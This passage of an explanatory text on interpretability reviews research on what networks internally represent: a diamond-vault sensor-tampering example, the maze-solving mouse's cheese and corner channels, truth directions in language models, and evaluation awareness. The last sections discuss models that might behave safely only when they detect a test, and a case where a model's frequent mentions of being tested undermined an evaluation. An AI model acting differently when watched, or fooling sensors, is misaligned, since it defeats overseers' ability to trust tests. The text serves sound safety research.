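The vault example supports this objection, since two networks trained on the same agreeing scenes could both learn to follow the picture. Convergence is better evidence when the networks have different sensors. If one learns from the camera and another from the scale, they could both be following the diamond but not the picture, which the scale network never receives. Even then, a photograph of the diamond would fool the camera network.

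### What a decisive test needs

Engineers can determine which of the two a network follows by creating scenes that separate them. As with the car and its headlights, they need both scenes with a photograph but no diamond and scenes in which the diamond is in place but something covers the lens.

They also need enough of these scenes. If a network follows the diamond in ten out of ten independent photograph scenes, its true failure rate on such scenes could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, they would need 299 scenes without a failure. Photographs appear in only one of every thousand ordinary scenes, so staging them is much quicker than finding them.

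Staging also gives the engineers labels they can trust, because they know where they put the diamond. They can write Diamond and Picture as separate variables, use the staged scenes as sources for swaps, and see which variable predicts the answers. The results apply to the kinds of deception they staged. If the AI system invents a kind of tampering that nobody understands, the engineers may have no scene that contains it, or no correct label for such a scene.

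The log is a sensor too, so a network might detect photographs only because the log records someone entering the vault. The engineers can test this by swapping or falsifying the log while leaving intact other evidence of the theft, such as a change in the weight on the scale. If a thief falsifies every input perfectly, the network receives what it would receive from an untouched vault, so no network could detect the theft, however well its internal variables matched the observer's model.

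## Results from trained systems: a goal square, truth and being tested

In a simulated world, researchers can easily create scenes where two possible causes of a behavior occur separately. It is harder to separate the truth of a statement from its proxies, or a test from something that looks like one, because changing either usually changes the wording too. Experiments on a maze-solving agent and on language models show how much this separation matters.

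### Cheese and the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for an agent's goal among its activations. The agent is a mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares, so going to that corner worked almost as well as going to the cheese. Researchers can move the cheese after training, as they moved the coin in CoinRun.

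Mini and colleagues studied 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, which they call the decision square. The mouse sometimes headed for the corner, but it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. It reached the cheese more often when the cheese was close to the corner or only a few steps from the decision square. A simple statistical model using three such distances predicted the outcome 82.4 percent of the time, so the mouse's choice depends partly on the layout.

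About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each position in a grid corresponds to a place in the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of the activations and found eleven channels with high values where the cheese was. They hypothesized that these channels affect the mouse by carrying the location of the cheese. The rival hypothesis was that the channels carry something else about the maze, such as the position of its walls.

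To separate the two, the researchers replaced the eleven channels with values from a run on a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The first figure need not be close to 100 percent, because the best first step can be the same for two cheese locations. Neither figure is an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because the researchers counted every move that changed, whether or not it changed as predicted.

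A second measure gave weaker support. Over every open square in 30 mazes, the swaps changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26 percent when the location of the cheese was random and 0.88 percent when it stayed the same. For eleven channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The location of the cheese therefore matters for the chosen channels and not for the random ones, but about two thirds of the effect remains when the location doesn't change. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the location. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's moves.

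The researchers then manually raised one activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that layer. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. This meets Harding's condition that a state can misrepresent, because the mouse went to a place with no cheese.

To measure how well the edit works, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and computed the probability that the mouse would take the direct route, averaged per step. On 13 × 13 mazes this was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Because these are per-step figures, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3 percent of the time with the single edit and about 2.6 percent with all eleven. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real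 cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of registering the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

The habit of heading for the corner seems to be partly separate from the response to cheese. In one experiment, the researchers computed the difference between the activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if there were no cheese. They computed a similar difference for the corner, using a version of the maze with a path that went further into it. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to go there. Making both changes at once had both effects. However, adding the cheese difference didn't attract the mouse to the cheese any more strongly, and subtracting the corner difference didn't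 weaken the corner habit.

When the researchers inserted channel values from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead. This fits its ordinary behaviour, because it often ignores cheese far from the corner. The best causal model of the mouse therefore has variables for both the cheese and the corner and a rule that depends on the distances between them.

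The swaps separated the location of the cheese from the rest of the maze, but the researchers never replaced the cheese with something else, so the channels might respond to anything of the same colour, as many of the line-seeking agents did. It is also unclear how far the details apply to other networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, placing the cheese in a corner region of a different size for each. In 13 of them, cheese near the corner attracted the mouse more, while the two trained with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right block.

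In a similar maze game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested training methods that can prevent the corner habit. Researchers have also studied language models by adding a difference between activations, including in work on truth and on being tested.

### Truth and negation

A probe can separate true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones almost perfectly, using a single direction in a language model's activations. Researchers often call this a truth direction. But the direction might instead track which words usually go together, or which claims are most common in text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the truth that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A false statement can be consistent with that majority if the mistake is common.

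Negation makes it possible to test whether a probe responds to truth or to word association. "Paris is in Australia" is false and "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but both pair a city with the wrong country. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, at every layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scored higher than every true one.

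In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost 1 on plain statements and almost 0 on negated ones. A direction that only registered the word "not" would score about 0.5 on the negated statements, since all of them contain it. We would expect a score near 0 if the direction tracked whether the city is in the country. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement, so this test does not rule out the hypothesis that it tracks truth there.

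The result also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the negation test with six topics and eight Llama models. Probes transferred on no topics in the weakest models, four in the middle group and all six in the strongest. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success and chose only one layer for each model. For the eight-billion-parameter models, they chose the twelfth or thirteenth layer. Poulis and colleagues found that around there, the direction that reverses under negation is as strong as the one that does not. Some of the failures might therefore disappear in a later layer.

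Bao and colleagues also ran the comparison on the eight-billion-parameter model with random weights. Probes on one topic scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The separation therefore comes from training rather than from the probe.

### Truth across topics and tasks

If a direction follows truth in general, it should work for any kind of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within a fictional story, and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55, little better than chance, on two kinds of lie.

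In the first kind, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. On this second set, a probe that followed literal truth should score close to 0 and one that followed the user's expectations should score close to 1, but the actual score fits neither hypothesis.

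But a probe trained on all the kinds scored well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some directions that separate true from false in almost every domain and others that work in only one. They also found that probes trained on ordinary facts detected the agreeable lies better before models were trained as chat assistants (a score of 0.74) than afterwards (about 0.6). Chat training therefore seems to move this kind of lie further from ordinary falsehood in the model's activations.

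The truth direction found by a probe can depend on how difficult the statements are, as well as on their subject. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject as the locations of cities but made the statements harder, for example by claiming that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one in some layers. Anyone who claims to have found a single truth direction should therefore specify the layer, the prompt and the type of statement.

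Some statements are neither true nor false as far as a model can tell. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Common probes, which have only two categories, often labelled such statements true or false with high confidence. A new probe with a third category did much better, and its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. However, the new probe may have learned to recognise the invented names as unfamiliar strings of letters. Tests on real but obscure places would help to separate this explanation from the idea that the third category tracks what a model can't judge true or false.

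### Truth and valid reasoning

The truth of a conclusion can be a proxy for the validity of an argument. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked ten models to judge the validity of short arguments. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world, so they tested whether the models confuse validity with truth. The arguments covered all four combinations of validity and truth. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion.

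The table gives the percentage of correct judgments by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the result after written reasoning in brackets.

| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100 (99) | 61 (93) |
| Invalid | 68 (87) | 98 (100) |

Without written reasoning, the model made most of its mistakes when validity and truth didn't match. Inside the model, the direction from "invalid" to "valid" was similar to the direction from "false" to "true". Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely. For two unrelated distinctions, one of which used the same vocabulary, it stayed between −0.17 and 0.17.

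Bertolazzi and colleagues then added each direction to the activations. The truth direction changed judgments of validity, and the validity direction changed judgments of truth. Models whose two directions were more similar also tended to confuse truth and validity more. The researchers then built a correction that separated the directions, which reduced the confusion and improved accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone because it shows that the overlap contributes to the errors.

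### Whether truth directions affect the answers

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions influence an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the model's activations and measured the change in the log ratio of the two probabilities.

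Directions specific to one domain raised the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5 percent more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, which makes the correct answer about 7 percent less likely relative to the wrong one. Both effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so they mostly changed its confidence rather than its answers.

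Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The general direction may mix factual truth with the difference between honest and agreeable answers, which has no bearing on a factual quiz. The direction specific to agreeable lies did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and the model doesn't use that sum even though a probe can read it. Either way, the direction that best detects falsehood across domains is not the one to use to improve answers. Sadeghi and Becker's result allows a third explanation, because pushing along a direction chosen for accurate reading often works poorly even if the model relies on the information.

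Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad obtained a different ranking. They stopped a statement just before its last words, as in "The city of Riga is in", and moved the model's state along a truth direction. They compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length, to exclude changes that make every word more or less likely. On a standardised scale, the direction from their own probe, which was also the best at classifying new subjects, had an effect of 0.44. The simplest direction, the difference between the averages for true and false statements, had an effect of 0.16.

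The two studies are compatible because they use "general" differently. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a direction general if it works for simple statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Ying and colleagues also require it to work for ethics, fiction and lies told to please a user, and a direction that broad may have less to do with recalling a fact.

A third direction in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's comparison had an effect of 0.41, almost as large as the best, although its probe classified statements much less accurately and transferred poorly to new subjects. This was partly because the test included statements about invented things, which the probe had never been trained to recognise. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a causal effect as proof of what a direction represents. Pushing along a direction can make correct endings more likely even if the direction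 also carries other information, or if it works through a link the model doesn't normally use, as a parasite feature does.

These tests separate truth from word association, at least in the middle layers of capable models, but not from agreement with most of the training text. They also show that models partly confuse truth with validity.

### Whether the situation is a test

A language model might refuse a harmful request because of what the request asks for, or because the situation resembles a safety test. Both explanations predict the same refusals in tests, but the second predicts worse behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model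 mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

The main proxy for a test is its format. Test questions often have lettered options or a fixed layout, while ordinary requests usually don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from whether a prompt was a test by having another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. For test material in a conversational format, the study used the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. The table shows how often, in percent, probes on a Llama model classified prompts as tests.

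| Training of the probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines from a benchmark | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions against ordinary requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned format rather than style. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on its output. The second probe shows that the model's activations contain information beyond format, but it doesn't show that they represent whether a prompt is a test. All the ordinary requests came from one collection of user conversations, so the probe may have learned to recognise what those users tend to ask about. Neither probe classified any of 920 safety benchmark prompts as a test. If the second probe had found a general sign of being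 tested, it should have recognised at least some of them.

Heidari and colleagues studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared whether the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, whether the model outputs a statement that it is being tested, and whether changing the activations changes its output. They derived a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of prompts that had the same format within each pair and differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator.

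In every model, this direction separated questions in an honesty benchmark from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but it did worse than chance in some other layers. The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model, acting as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. The internal signal did not predict which answers would mention a test. Its correlation with such mentions never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the correlation was no stronger than for a random direction.

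The researchers intervened on four of the six models. Moving the activations towards the "evaluator" side made the models more likely to say they were being tested. The largest increases ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 points on the judge's scale of 0 to 3, although the results for one model were irregular. Moving the activations the other way had little consistent effect, because the models already rarely mentioned tests.

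This shows that the direction can affect a model's output about being tested. But a direction taken from prompts about evaluators might only make words about evaluation more likely, so the result doesn't show that the model treats the situation as a test. Heidari and colleagues also didn't measure whether the intervention made the models behave better or worse, and they say that their results don't establish strategic behaviour.

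In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how often 35 models complied with harmful requests under different descriptions of the situation. The models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 12.2 percent when the prompt presented the situation as real, and to 13.2 percent when it said that a grader would assess the answer. If good behaviour depended on a sign of being tested, these two descriptions should have had opposite effects. Their similar effects suggest that any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious.

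Nayan and colleagues also intervened on the activations of one eight-billion-parameter model, along a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. This changed the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests, while random directions had no such effect. However, the model became safer when they moved its activations towards "ordinary use" and less safe when they moved them towards "test", which is the reverse of what we would expect from a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The direction has some influence on safety, but this experiment does not support the worry that prompted it, and results from one small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

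Measures of evaluation awareness also give inconsistent results. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their 37 models, and only one of the fifteen pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the description of the situation changed. The models relied heavily on format to recognise tests. The best model had an AUROC of 0.71 on ordinary transcripts, but no model scored above 0.62 on Devbunova's prompts, where format and purpose vary separately.

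### Comparing the three cases

The maze experiments give the clearest answer because the researchers changed the suspected object, the cheese, and intervened on the network in the same test. They knew where the cheese was in each source maze and could keep it there while changing everything else. This let them attribute much of the channels' effect at the decision square to the cheese and detect that some of the effect had other causes.

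Studies of truth have used statements that separate truth from its proxies mostly to test probes. Their interventions mostly measure whether a direction makes correct answers more likely. The study of validity comes closest to combining such statements with interventions, since its arguments vary validity and truth independently and its interventions change how the model judges those arguments. Researchers could repeat the interventions for the other directions on negated statements and common misconceptions, to see whether the model's answers move towards the truth or towards the more familiar wording.

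Studies of evaluation awareness show that some variable related to tests, or to talk about tests, can affect what a model says and sometimes how safely it behaves. They don't yet show that the variable represents being tested. A more decisive experiment would make the same harmful request in a test and in ordinary use, presenting each situation in both a test-like format and an ordinary one. Researchers would then swap the internal state suspected of representing being tested, first between runs that differ only in whether the situation is a test, then between runs that differ only in format. If the first swap changed whether the model complied and the second did not, the model's good behaviour would depend on a sign of being tested.
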